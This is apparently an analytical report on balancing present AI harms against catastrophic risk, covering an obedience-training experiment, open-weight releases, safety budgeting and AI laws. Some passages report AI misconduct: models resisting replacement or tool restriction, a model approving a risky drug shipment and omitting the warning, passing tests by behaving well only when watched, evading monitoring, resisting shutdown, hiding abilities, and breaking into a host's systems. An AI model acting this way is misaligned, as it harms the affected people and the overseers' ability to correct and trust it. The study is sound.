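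The training method was a version of constitutional AI. A model first answers a request, such as one for help stealing a grandfather's wallet. A model that has been given the constitution then criticises and rewrites the answer, and the researchers train the final model on the rewritten version. Del Pinal and colleagues used this method on a small model, Mistral-7B, and two larger ones, Qwen3.5-35B and Mistral Large. They trained each version of the small model on 1,000 examples, half about safety and half about being helpful, and then on up to 1,000 more.

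To measure existential risk, the researchers asked the small models whether they would say each of 779 statements, such as that they wanted as much power and influence as possible. Another AI judged whether each answer would be dangerous if it came from a far more capable system. The table shows the percentage of risky answers after the largest amount of ordinary safety training.

| Subject of the statements | Virtuous | Generic | Subordinate |
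|---|---|---|---|
| All 13 subjects | 48.8 | 44.2 | 21.8 |
| Independence from human oversight | 50.0 | 28.3 | 3.3 |
| Acquiring power | 31.7 | 33.3 | 16.7 |
| Becoming more creative | 85.0 | 88.3 | 43.3 |

To measure misuse, Del Pinal and colleagues used HarmBench, a standard set of requests for help with weapons, cybercrime, harassment and other harmful acts. Before any safety training, the small model gave unsafe answers to 96 per cent of the requests. Training generally made the models safer, but the subordinate ones, which had been the safest on existential risk, were consistently less safe than the other two kinds. When the researchers further trained a generic model in subordination, it gave fewer risky answers about existential risk but became significantly easier to misuse.

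They also tested the larger models as office assistants. In some scenarios the assistant learned that the company planned to replace it or restrict its access to tools, and the virtuous models resisted such plans more than the subordinate ones did. In others an employer ordered the assistant to do something harmful, such as releasing a new drug even though the company's chief medical officer had warned that about 3 per cent of patients might have a serious reaction. Across ten cases of this kind, with at least 240 runs of each, the virtuous models behaved significantly more safely than the subordinate ones. They were not reliably virtuous, though. In one run of the drug case, a virtuous model authorised the shipment and left the warning out of its message to the medical team.

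The explanation seems right. A model that obeys people in authority, even against its own judgement, will sometimes obey the wrong people. But the title overstates the results. The virtuous and generic models' overall rates of risky answers differed by only 4.6 percentage points, which could be chance, and the virtuous model was no more power-seeking. Both gave fewer risky answers than the model did before safety training (64.7 per cent). Some of the "risky" answers also look harmless, such as wanting to be more creative.

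The test has other limits. None of the models is anywhere near powerful enough to threaten humanity, so the results concern attitudes and behaviour that might be dangerous in a stronger system. AI judges did the scoring, and giving them less discretion shrank the gap between the virtuous and subordinate models from 27 percentage points to about 18. The constitutions were also extreme. Most developers would want a model that accepts correction from its legitimate operators but still refuses to help with a crime, and Del Pinal and colleagues leave other constitutions to future work. Their experiment shows that a crude form of obedience has a drawback, but a better constitution might reduce it.

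Misuse can also be catastrophic, as Del Pinal and colleagues note, so the conflict is not only between present and future harm. Suppose training AI to be obedient cuts the chance that it kills all 8 billion people by 1 in 100,000, but raises the chance that someone uses it to cause a pandemic with 80 million deaths by 1 in 1,000. Each change shifts expected deaths by 80,000, so they cancel out. The better choice depends on whether the greater danger comes from the AI itself or from people who misuse it.

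### Publishing a model's weights

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone with enough computing power can download, run and modify the model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in November.

In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) says that people can run open-weight models privately, adapt them to particular tasks and use them for safety research. A hospital could use such a model without sending patients' records to a technology company. The experiment on obedience relied on models whose weights the researchers could retrain. Publishing weights can therefore help with both near-term harm and catastrophic risk.

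The danger of publishing a model's weights is that users can remove the safeguards, and the developer can't recall the model. A company that keeps its weights private can close a criminal's account or repair a fault for every user at once. People who never chose to use the model bear much of the risk of publication, including anyone whose bank, hospital or power supply is attacked.

How much danger a release adds depends on what is already available. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, reports that part of this comparison used 70 tests of narrow hacking skills. In December, AISI found that Kimi K3.1 Pro performed about as well as Claude Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest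 one.

The delay before open models catch up gives defenders a few months to find and repair weaknesses while companies can still restrict access to the most capable models. Open developers can also use the delay to argue for publishing, since releasing a model doesn't extend what AI can do if a closed model has had the same abilities for months. But the release lets more people use those abilities without supervision. Comparing each model only with the latest ones can also hide a gradual rise in danger. AISI found that the gap between open and closed models had broadly held, while the hacking ability of freely available models had grown.

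Suppose that publishing a model would save 1,000 lives a year for ten years, as many as measure A, but might also allow an attack that kills 80 million people. Publication does more harm than good if it raises the chance of that attack by more than 1.25 in 10,000. Waiting six months for more tests would mean about 500 fewer lives saved, so it is worthwhile if the tests lead to changes that lower the chance of the attack by more than 6.25 in a million. Another reason to test first is that the developer can still publish after waiting but can't withdraw the weights after publishing. This doesn't justify keeping every model closed, because most are too weak to help anyone kill millions of people and some of the people who would benefit have no good alternative.

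### Removing dangerous material from training data

A developer can also try to make a model less dangerous before publishing it, for example by filtering its training data. Jha and colleagues cite filtering as a measure that several camps can support, since it may reduce both present harm and the risk of takeover with little loss of useful abilities. Moonshot's release is a good test of whether it does.

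Moonshot noticed that its model got steadily better at hacking as training continued. According to Maier (2026) in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the company traced this to security-related text in the general training data and security tasks in a later stage of training. It removed both from the version it planned to publish but kept the ordinary programming tasks. It then gave the model three attempts to exploit recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel. The model received the source code and a short hint, and had to make the software run code that the model chose.

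A version trained without the filter succeeded on 90.5 per cent of the tasks, and the published version on 81 per cent. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives scores of 33.3 per cent for the earlier Kimi K3 and 85.7 per cent for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model. The filter therefore removed only about a sixth of the improvement since K3.

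The filter doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, which is a real gain for someone whose software has a single flaw. It means less if an attacker can choose between several. With two flaws, and if success on one is independent of success on the other, the chance of exploiting at least one falls only from

1 − 0.095² ≈ 0.99 to 1 − 0.19² ≈ 0.96

or from 99 to 96 per cent. The published model is also the one that matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, so the filter left it with a great deal of hacking ability.

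One likely reason is that hacking and programming require much the same knowledge. A model that can find and repair an error in a large program has learned most of what it needs to exploit such an error. Filtering might work better for a subject that overlaps less with ordinary work, such as handling a particular virus, but Moonshot's result doesn't show whether it would.

The filter protects people whom attackers would otherwise have harmed. It also hinders defenders, because security teams write exploits too, to show that a flaw is real and needs repair. Maier reports Moonshot's argument that open models help people who check old software that rarely gets a security review. Those people lose some of that help, and those who can't afford a closed model lose the most. Moonshot's figures don't show how much the cuts reduced ordinary programming ability. The loss was probably small, since the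 published model still scored 65.7 per cent on a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4 per cent.

Filtering is easier to undo than publication. Moonshot could put the material back if defenders turned out to need it more than attackers did. But once the weights are public, other people can also train the model on the missing material, and Moonshot can't stop them. If the filter proves too weak, the company can improve it only for the next model, because copies of this one will stay in use.

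## How should effort be divided among safety measures?

So far the regulator has had to choose between all of measure A and all of measure B, but it could also hire half of A's inspectors and half of B's researchers. Inspectors who start with the most popular chatbots will find many of the worst dangers early, so suppose that half of A's budget saves 8,000 of the 10,000 lives that the full budget would save. Suppose also that half of B's budget achieves 80 per cent of B's full effect. If all of B would cut the chance of extinction by 1.25 in a million, either measure alone saves 10,000 lives in expectation, while half of each saves 16,000. Splitting the money saves more lives than A alone if B's full effect is above about 0.3 in a million, and more than B alone if that effect is below 5 in a million. A split would therefore still be the best of the three choices if the regulator's estimate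 of B were wrong by almost a factor of four in either direction.

### Why the first money does the most

In *Areas of endeavour*, Cotton-Barratt explains why returns diminish in a field made up of many separate problems. Suppose thirty problems are equally useful to solve, but ten cost $1 million each, ten cost $10 million each and ten cost $100 million each. Solving the cheapest ten costs $10 million, the next ten $100 million and the last ten $1 billion, so each step does the same good for ten times the money. Returns like these are roughly logarithmic, so each doubling of total spending adds about the same benefit. The pattern holds fairly well even if researchers can't tell the easy problems from the hard ones. It breaks down near the beginning and end of a field, or when one discovery matters far more than all the others.

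Suppose the regulator has $100 million to divide between catastrophic risk and present harm. If both had received the same amount, it thinks the next dollar would do three times as much good against catastrophe. With logarithmic returns and *x* million dollars spent on catastrophe, the total benefit is

3 ln *x* + ln(100 − *x*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The next dollar adds 3/*x* to one side or 1/(100 − *x*) to the other. The best split makes these equal:

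3/*x* = 1/(100 − *x*), so *x* = 75

The regulator allocates 75 per cent of its money to measures against catastrophe and 25 per cent to measures against present harm. If the split were 90 to 10, the next dollar would do three times as much good against present harm as against catastrophe, so the regulator should move money back to present harm.

The answer depends on how quickly returns fall as spending grows. *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility* reports that Open Philanthropy now treats returns to its grants as logarithmic by default, but that in 2021 it modeled returns as falling more slowly for GiveWell, which recommends charities. In *Worldview Diversification*, Karnofsky (2016) guessed that ten times the money would do about twice as much good at the level of spending Open Philanthropy was considering. The table applies each assumption to the same weights of 3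 to 1.

| How returns fall | Catastrophe | Present harm |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 100% | 0% |
| As in the GiveWell model | 95% | 5% |
| Ten times the money always does twice the good | 83% | 17% |
| Logarithmically | 75% | 25% |

The split depends even more on the weights. If long-term risk had 1,000 times the weight of present harm, logarithmic returns would leave present harm with only 0.1 per cent of the money. Karnofsky accepts that a difference in weight of several orders of magnitude probably outweighs diminishing returns, so the argument for splitting the money won't persuade a longtermist who expects 10^14 future lives to spend much on present harm.

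The formula also applies to all funders' combined spending. Suppose other funders have already spent $300 million on catastrophe and $20 million on present harm. With the regulator's $100 million, the total is $420 million, which the formula divides into $315 million for catastrophe and $105 million for present harm. The regulator should therefore give $15 million to catastrophe and $85 million to present harm, even though it considers catastrophe the more important problem.

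### When splitting wastes money

Some measures achieve nothing below a minimum size. Suppose that work on present harm requires a testing laboratory that costs $40 million and is useless until finished. Spending a quarter of the $100 million on it would achieve nothing, so the regulator should fund it fully or not at all. Taking $40 million from catastrophe research would lose about three quarters of the good that doubling that research's budget would add, so the laboratory has to do at least that much good to be worth building. Small funders face the same difficulty, since four of them with $10 million each can build the laboratory only if they pool their money.

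Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, question whether returns fall steeply for existential risk. Cutting a constant yearly risk of extinction from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent lengthens humanity's expected survival from 100 years to 1,000, and another tenfold cut lengthens it to 10,000. This is a good point if all future people count. For people alive today, however, the first cut removes 0.9 percentage points of yearly risk and the second only 0.09. The argument also leaves out how much effort each cut takes, and later cuts may take much more.

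### Ranking the measures

Funders commonly compare problems by scale, tractability and neglect. Scale is how much good a complete solution would do. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in resources would solve, and neglect is how little other people are spending on it. With logarithmic returns, these combine into a simple formula:

value of the next dollar = scale × tractability / money already committed

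If two problems are equal in scale and tractability, and one has $10 million in funding and the other $100 million, the next dollar does ten times as much good on the more neglected one. But people may be neglecting a problem because nobody knows how to solve it, and more money may do little good in a neglected field that is still below its minimum useful size.

Reversibility and urgency matter too. The regulator can try inspections for a year and stop if they don't work. Because of this option value, it needs less evidence to start them than to permit something it can't undo. Urgency depends on how long a measure takes to have an effect. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, in *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), gives the example of MD5, a method for checking that nobody has altered a file. Experts knew of its weaknesses in 1996 and attackers could exploit them by 2004, yet many systems still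 used it in 2020.

Barak is replying to people who hope that AI will soon do the safety research itself. He expects AI to help a great deal, but a discovery is of little use if nobody has built the means to apply it. For example, finding software flaws protects people only if their computers can already receive fixes and check that the fixes are genuine. A small amount of spending on monitoring and emergency procedures may therefore need to come before a much larger research programme.

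Measure A does well on tractability and reversibility. The case for B depends on scale and, if advanced AI is close, on urgency.

### Early or late?

The best time to do safety work depends on when the danger will arrive, which nobody knows. Ord, in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), argues that waiting can help, because people who study a distant danger may choose the wrong problem or do slowly what later tools would make easy. He thought it plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But training people, finding supporters and correcting a mistaken strategy are better done early, because their benefits have longer to grow. Some research also has to start early because each stage depends on the one before.

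That advice suited a time when experts' median date for human-level AI was 2040 or later. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, explains why an unlikely early date may still deserve most of today's effort. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that AI arrives early and an 80 per cent chance that it arrives late, and that funders have $100 million now. If it arrives late, others will have spent a further $900 million on the late problem by then. With logarithmic returns, even the last of today's dollars does

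0.2 / 100 = 0.002

units of good if all of today's money goes to the early problem, against 0.8 / 900, or about 0.0009, for a dollar added to the late one. All $100 million should go to the early problem, although it is four times less likely to be the one people face.

Work today can also attract later work, which changes the result. Cotton-Barratt built one model that ignores this effect and another in which attention to a problem keeps growing in proportion to the work already done. He used the median guesses of a few colleagues at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to compare AI within 20 years with AI in the 50 years after that. Without growth, extra work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as work on the late one. With growth, work on the late problem was about 1.5 times as valuable. The guesses are now dated, and they varied enough for one person's figures to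 reverse another's conclusion. The finding that remains useful is that neither problem was worth orders of magnitude more than the other.

In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives transformative AI about a 1 in 5 chance of arriving within five years, with an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. A book that takes five years to have an effect therefore keeps about 80 per cent of the value it would otherwise have. If the chance of arrival within five years were 80 per cent, the book would keep only 20 per cent. The table shows how the arrival date affects several kinds of work.

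| Work | If AI arrives within a few years | If it arrives in a few decades |
|---|---|---|
| Controls for systems much like today's | Most useful, as there is no time for anything else | May be obsolete |
| Founding a research field or training students | Mostly lost | Can grow for decades |
| Raising money and gaining influence | Useful only if someone can use them quickly | Useful whatever the danger turns out to be |
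| Plans that depend on today's politicians and companies | May fit well | Probably out of date |

Ord wants governments to prepare more for early AI, but he suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus on it too much and neglect projects that need five years or more. His example is AI governance, which was barely a field when he first heard of it ten years ago and now has hundreds of practitioners. This shows that slow work can succeed, but we can't infer how often it does, because fields that failed to grow are less likely to be mentioned. The example is still a good reason for the regulator to put some of B's money into training, even if most goes to urgent research.

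### Measures that serve both aims

The regulator would have an easier choice if one measure reduced both kinds of risk. Kasirzadeh (2025), in *From Doomsday to Due Diligence*, argues that many measures do, and wants AI safety to borrow more from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. She and Balint Gyevnar reviewed 383 papers on AI safety published up to November 2023. About two thirds proposed or tested practical remedies, and very few dealt explicitly with extinction. So much safety research already concerns ordinary failures, but that doesn't mean its remedies would also prevent a catastrophe.

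Incident reporting collects failures that look isolated so that people can find a common cause. Kasirzadeh proposes a confidential database of near misses, like the one in aviation. Airlines now have about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, according to *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, but it took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre roughly a hundredfold, and reporting was only one of many improvements. For AI, the FBI's figures for 2025 are a better guide. When the bureau separated out complaints that mentioned AI, it could see that investment scams made up most of the losses, so investigators know where to look. This is evidence that reports reveal patterns, but not that they reduce fraud. Reporting also works only for failures that people notice and survive. A database would help against chatbots that repeatedly give the wrong drug dose, but a system that concealed its aims until it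 could act might produce no near misses to report.

**Independent audits** help because developers benefit from flattering results and outsiders can give rival models the same test. Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3.1 Pro showed that filtering the training data had made the model somewhat worse at hacking. The UK AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that the filtered model still did about as well as a strong closed model on three simulated networks, which Moonshot's figures had not shown. The weights were already public by then, so the finding came too late to stop the release, though it could still warn defenders.

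Audits are also less reliable for the most serious risks, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A chatbot that makes unintentional mistakes about medicine will make them in the test too, but a system with dangerous aims might pass by behaving well only while it is being tested.

**Security** protects bank customers from thieves and may also stop terrorists, or an AI system itself, from taking control of a power grid. Barak considers detection even more important than refusing harmful requests. A criminal who faces only refusals has to get round them once, whereas a criminal who faces monitoring has to escape notice every time. If monitoring had an independent 5 per cent chance of catching each request, the chance of catching someone who made 100 would be

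1 − 0.95^100 ≈ 0.99

or 99 per cent. The best recent evidence for restricting access is indirect. It is the AI Security Institute's estimate that open models lag a few months behind closed ones at hacking, which gives defenders a start. How many flaws defenders repair in that time is another matter. The aims separate over privacy, since monitoring that catches a would-be terrorist can also help a government watch its critics. Nor does security against outsiders restrain a reckless company that owns the model.

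Interpretability research studies what happens inside a model, which might reveal both racial bias and hidden aims. Barak expects it to be useful for diagnosis, such as checking which of two training methods produces more deception. He doubts it will become reliable enough to monitor or steer a system, because he suspects a model's internal workings are too messy for any simple description to be right 99.999 per cent of the time. A tool that is right 95 per cent of the time could still help developers find biased behaviour, but it would be a poor last defence against catastrophe. Hendrycks and Mazeika make a similar case for anomaly detection, which alerts operators when a system behaves unusually. It can already help catch misuse, but they say only that it could possibly detect deception in future.

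Legal liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm by making them pay for it. This incentive weakens relative to the harm once damages exceed what a company can pay. At $10 million a life, a company worth $1 trillion could pay for 100,000 deaths. A disaster that killed 80 million people would cost its shareholders no more than one that killed 100,000. Liability also couldn't be enforced after human extinction, because nobody would be left to bring a claim.

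Shared measures are therefore good candidates for early funding, but they don't replace B. A regulator that spent everything on reporting, audits and liability would help most with visible, repeated failures and least with a sudden loss of control.

### Choosing when moral views conflict

The weights of 3 to 1 came from a regulator that knew what it valued. Suppose instead that it has 90 per cent credence (confidence) in the view that only people alive today count, and 10 per cent in the view that future people count equally. If B cuts the chance of extinction by 0.5 in a million and 100 billion people would live in the future, B saves 4,000 lives on the first view and 54,000 on the second, while A saves 10,000 on both.

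The simplest rule, which favours A, is to follow the view with the highest credence. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) points out that the result of this rule depends on how one counts theories. Someone with 90 per cent credence in utilitarianism, divided equally between ten versions, has only 9 per cent in each, and so would follow egoism if they had 10 per cent credence in it.

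Another rule weights each view's verdict by its credence, as people do with uncertain facts. B's score is

0.9 × 4,000 + 0.1 × 54,000 = 9,000

so A still wins narrowly. But if 10^14 people are still to come, B saves 50 million lives on the longtermist view, and a credence of 0.1 per cent in that view is enough to give B a score above 50,000. Newberry and Ord call this problem fanaticism, since a view that almost nobody believes can decide everything by claiming enormous stakes. The rule also assumes that a life saved is worth the same amount on both views, and philosophers have no accepted way to compare value across moral theories.

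In a moral parliament, each view gets delegates in proportion to its credence. The delegates bargain and then vote. In the version Newberry and Ord prefer, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. With 90 delegates for A and 10 for B, B would have a 10 per cent chance of receiving the whole budget. Diminishing returns give both groups a reason to avoid that lottery. A guaranteed tenth of the money would achieve more than a tenth of B's benefit, and A would lose only the least useful tenth of its funding. They could therefore agree on a split of 90 to 10, which neither group would choose alone.

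The choice between these rules matters a great deal. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, built a tool to apply different rules to the same moral views and charitable projects. In one test, its researchers modelled the views of people in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. Following the most popular view strongly favoured preventing catastrophes. Weighting by credence divided the money between AI and shrimp welfare, while the rules based on bargaining or separate budgets spread it widely. The projects were hypothetical and the researchers found it hard to agree on the inputs, so the test is no guide to which causes are best. It does show that accepting moral uncertainty doesn't by itself imply a balanced portfolio.

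Separate budgets are the most practical of these methods. Karnofsky defends putting substantial money behind each plausible "worldview", a set of debatable beliefs about facts, values and method that favours one kind of giving. He imagines ten worldviews, one of which is five times as good as each of the others. If ten times the money does only twice the good, putting everything into the best one produces 2 × 5 = 10 units of good, while dividing the money equally produces 5 + 9 = 14. He adds that people who didn't yet know which of them would be rich might agree to fund one another's causes, since the rich person would lose at most half of the good they could do and the others would gain far more.

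Sempere (2023), in *A flaw in a simple version of worldview diversification*, objects that fixed budgets miss trades that would benefit everyone. Suppose that $1 million can save 20 lives from present harm or cut the risk of extinction by 1 in a billion this year, and can save 5 lives or cut the risk by 4 in a billion next year. If $1 million is lent from the catastrophe budget to the present-harm budget this year and repaid next year, the two budgets together save 15 more lives and cut the risk by a further 3 in a billion. Sempere would rather estimate the relative value of the causes, but admits that such estimates are rudimentary for speculative work on the long-term future. Loans between the budgets achieve much of the gain without that comparison, though someone still has to predict next year's opportunities.

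### The same measure for different reasons

People can sometimes avoid the moral question. In *Bridging the gap*, Stix and Maas recommend an "incompletely theorized agreement", a term from constitutional law for an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. They think it suits cases where the underlying dispute won't be settled soon and the practical problem is urgent. Their precedents include the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the group of scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty that limited them.

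For AI, their examples include limits on military uses, measures against disinformation, and rules against hidden manipulation by governments or companies. People who want to protect privacy and independence now can support the same law as people who fear that a future regime could use the same tools to fix its values in place for ever. Baum had made a related proposal in 2018, adding that campaigners will often do better to emphasise present AI, because politicians and researchers are more interested in it.

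The main objection is that agreement can hide conflicts between the groups' aims. Both groups might support the "responsible release" of AI models, although one wants the weights published so that outsiders can look for bias and the other wants them kept secret so that nobody can remove the safeguards. Stix and Maas recognise this danger and warn that such agreements may break down without notice when AI changes, and that a hasty one can cut short a discussion that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst result is agreement on a vague principle, which discourages debate without producing any action.

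Their remedy is to agree on specific policies, such as a certification scheme with named tests. This still requires dividing effort between risks. If auditors have 1,000 hours for each model, time spent testing for biased hiring decisions can't be spent testing for biological weapons risks. A law that requires only "adequate testing" leaves auditors to make that choice in private. If the law names the tests and the hours for each, it may lose some supporters, but the rest will know what they agreed to and can change the division when a model's abilities change.

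## How do laws and company rules weigh the two kinds of risk?

Lawmakers and companies weigh the two kinds of risk mostly by defining what counts as a catastrophe. The strictest duties apply to harms that meet the definition, and other laws and policies deal with the rest. No major AI law gives officials a figure like the break-even reduction.

### Europe's broad definition

The EU's AI Act covers both kinds of risk. It addresses most present harms by regulating how people use AI. It bans a few uses and imposes duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that screens job applicants. For the most capable general-purpose models, it also regulates the model itself by requiring developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks".

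The EU AI Act defines systemic risks as those that are specific to the most capable models and could spread widely and do significant harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It sets no minimum number of deaths, so discrimination could count if a popular model caused enough of it. ASIS International quotes a European Commission statement that lists risks to fundamental rights alongside help with biological weapons and loss of control.

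In practice, weapons and loss of control get more attention. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU AI Act. Developers who sign it must consider a wide range of possible harms, but the code names only four that they must always treat as systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, large cyberattacks, loss of control, and harmful manipulation. A developer might consider discrimination and conclude that its model poses no systemic risk of that kind, but it can't dismiss the four named risks at that stage.

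Under the Code, developers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, judge whether the model meets them and decide whether to go ahead. The Commission can challenge the result, but the Code gives it no maximum probability to enforce. One developer could accept a 1 in 100,000 chance of a pandemic that kills 80 million people, while another accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance. The expected death toll would be 800 for the first and 80,000 for the second, yet both might meet their own criteria.

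### Fifty people or a billion dollars

American states have put numbers on severity. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish their methods for handling catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents. Brookings puts the number of companies it covers at about five to eight. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of the following:

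- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The threshold of 50 people is low compared with the 8 billion deaths in the running example, so an incident that injures 51 people falls into the same legal category as one that ends humanity. But the other conditions exclude far more harm than the threshold does. Suppose that dangerous medical chatbots kill 1,000 people a year, the harm that measure A would prevent. That is twenty times the threshold, yet none of it is catastrophic under SB 53, because the patients die in separate incidents and bad medical advice isn't on the law's list. The $893 million in AI-related fraud that Americans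 reported to the FBI for 2025 probably wouldn't count either, because it was spread across more than 22,000 complaints and many of the thefts presumably had a human criminal in charge.

The law does treat some smaller harms as warnings. A developer must tell the state within 15 days if it loses control of a model and even one person is hurt. It must also report a model that deceives it to get around its monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't have to report deception that testers deliberately provoke.

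SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a "material" risk has to be. A 1 in a million chance of extinction means 8,000 expected deaths, far more than in an accident that is certain to kill 51 people. But a developer could plausibly call that chance immaterial, so the law's numbers alone don't determine which risks it covers.

New York's RAISE Act originally had a higher threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage (Davis Wright Tremaine, *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*, December 2025). Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced this with California's definition (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. An earlier draft of California's bill also had a higher threshold, of 100 people (MultiState, *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*).

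Both states thus halved the number of people from 100 to 50 but kept the $1 billion. If the two thresholds were meant to represent equal harm, this would double the value of a life from $10 million to $20 million, which presumably nobody intended. California's officials must review every year which models and developers SB 53 should cover, but they aren't required to review the 50-person threshold.

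Other laws can cover harms outside these definitions. Fisher Phillips, a law firm, notes that most state AI laws and bills address issues such as bias, discrimination and consumer protection, and ZwillGen (2025) mentions state proposals on companion chatbots and mental health treatment. Separate laws make sense when the remedies differ, but they also allow a developer to meet one standard of safety and fail another. Wang pointed out that a model could be safe under SB 1047, the stricter California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and still violate the White House's 2022 principles on AI, which emphasised discrimination and other everyday harm.

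### What makes a company stop

The leading developers also have their own frameworks for severe risks, and most set a much higher threshold than SB 53 does. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic deliberately avoided SB 53's definition in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which gives no numerical threshold.

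| Rule | People killed or seriously hurt | Economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | No number | No number |
| SB 53, and the RAISE Act as amended | More than 50 | More than $1 billion |
| RAISE Act before amendment | 100 or more | $1 billion |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | No number, but "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | No number |

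OpenAI's framework focuses on biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in one of these areas needs safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

A danger makes this list only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, "net new" and either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria exclude much present harm. Fraud isn't new, and chatbots that slowly make people lonelier do no sudden damage. The criteria would also exclude much of Kasirzadeh's accumulative route to catastrophe, in which no single step is severe. But requiring dangers to be measurable can count against long-term ones too. OpenAI studies whether a model might copy itself and resist shutdown, or hide its abilities in tests,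 but these risks don't yet trigger its strictest safeguards on their own. The criteria fit a sudden attack with AI-designed weapons better than they fit everyday harm or the more speculative ways of losing control.

Anthropic's thresholds cover two levels of help with chemical and biological weapons, AI that could sabotage the institutions that rely on it, and AI that could automate research. Its table has no separate threshold for hacking. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* covers weapons, hacking, automated AI research and models that might undermine human control. It also covers harmful manipulation, which OpenAI handles outside its own framework.

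All these companies have other policies for ordinary harm. Anthropic refers readers to its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society. OpenAI uses product rules and monitoring to counter political manipulation, and its public policy agenda (OpenAI, 2026) lists youth safety and deepfakes separately from the safety of its most advanced models. This separate budgeting keeps the stakes of extinction from crowding out work on present harm. Its drawback is that only the rules for catastrophic risk can halt development. Neither Anthropic's nor OpenAI's framework provides for a halt when many separate injuries add up.

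New laws have already made OpenAI consider more kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with SB 53 and the EU's Code, uses the threshold of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage and includes harmful manipulation. OpenAI therefore now has two definitions of severe risk. The broader one may change little, because the company calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers to monitor products after release. For the other risks, it says it has treated models as dangerous when it couldn't rule out that they had crossed a threshold. That is a sensible way to handle uncertainty, though OpenAI still decides how much remaining risk to accept.

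### When a threshold arrives

A threshold doesn't restrict a company until a model reaches it. In August 2026, OpenAI concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for hacking. Another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks, kept its largest planned training run on hold and began to rewrite the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model and described stronger safeguards for its release.

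The episode is evidence that a voluntary rule can make a company give up something valuable. It also shows how much such a rule depends on the company. In the 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the document before any model reached the Critical level, but in mid-August it was still rewriting the framework after concluding that Astra might already have reached that level. A company that writes its standard after finishing a model has a strong incentive to write one the model can meet. But most of the old thresholds dated from 2023, and keeping to an outdated rule could have left dangers unaddressed.

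Anthropic made a more basic change in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy committed it to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. The new version separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic promises only its own part unconditionally. It still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead, or if all its closest competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match. Version 3.4 was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on 2 December.

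The company's reason is that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Its chief executive and one other officer decide whether a model's benefits justify its risks. If their case depends heavily on the claim that competitors' systems are dangerous anyway, the board and a separate trust must also approve their decision.

An expected-value comparison should ask what difference one company makes, just as the regulator asks what difference measure B makes. But even a small change in the risk of extinction can matter a great deal. Suppose that AI developers together create a 1 per cent chance of extinction, and that if one of them stopped, the others would take over most of its work, so that the chance fell by only 1 in 10,000. That would still save eighty times as many lives in expectation as measure A. Anthropic could reply that its departure would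 raise the risk, because the industry would lose a careful developer. That reply is hard to test, and any developer that thinks itself more careful than the others can make it.

### From safety to security in Britain

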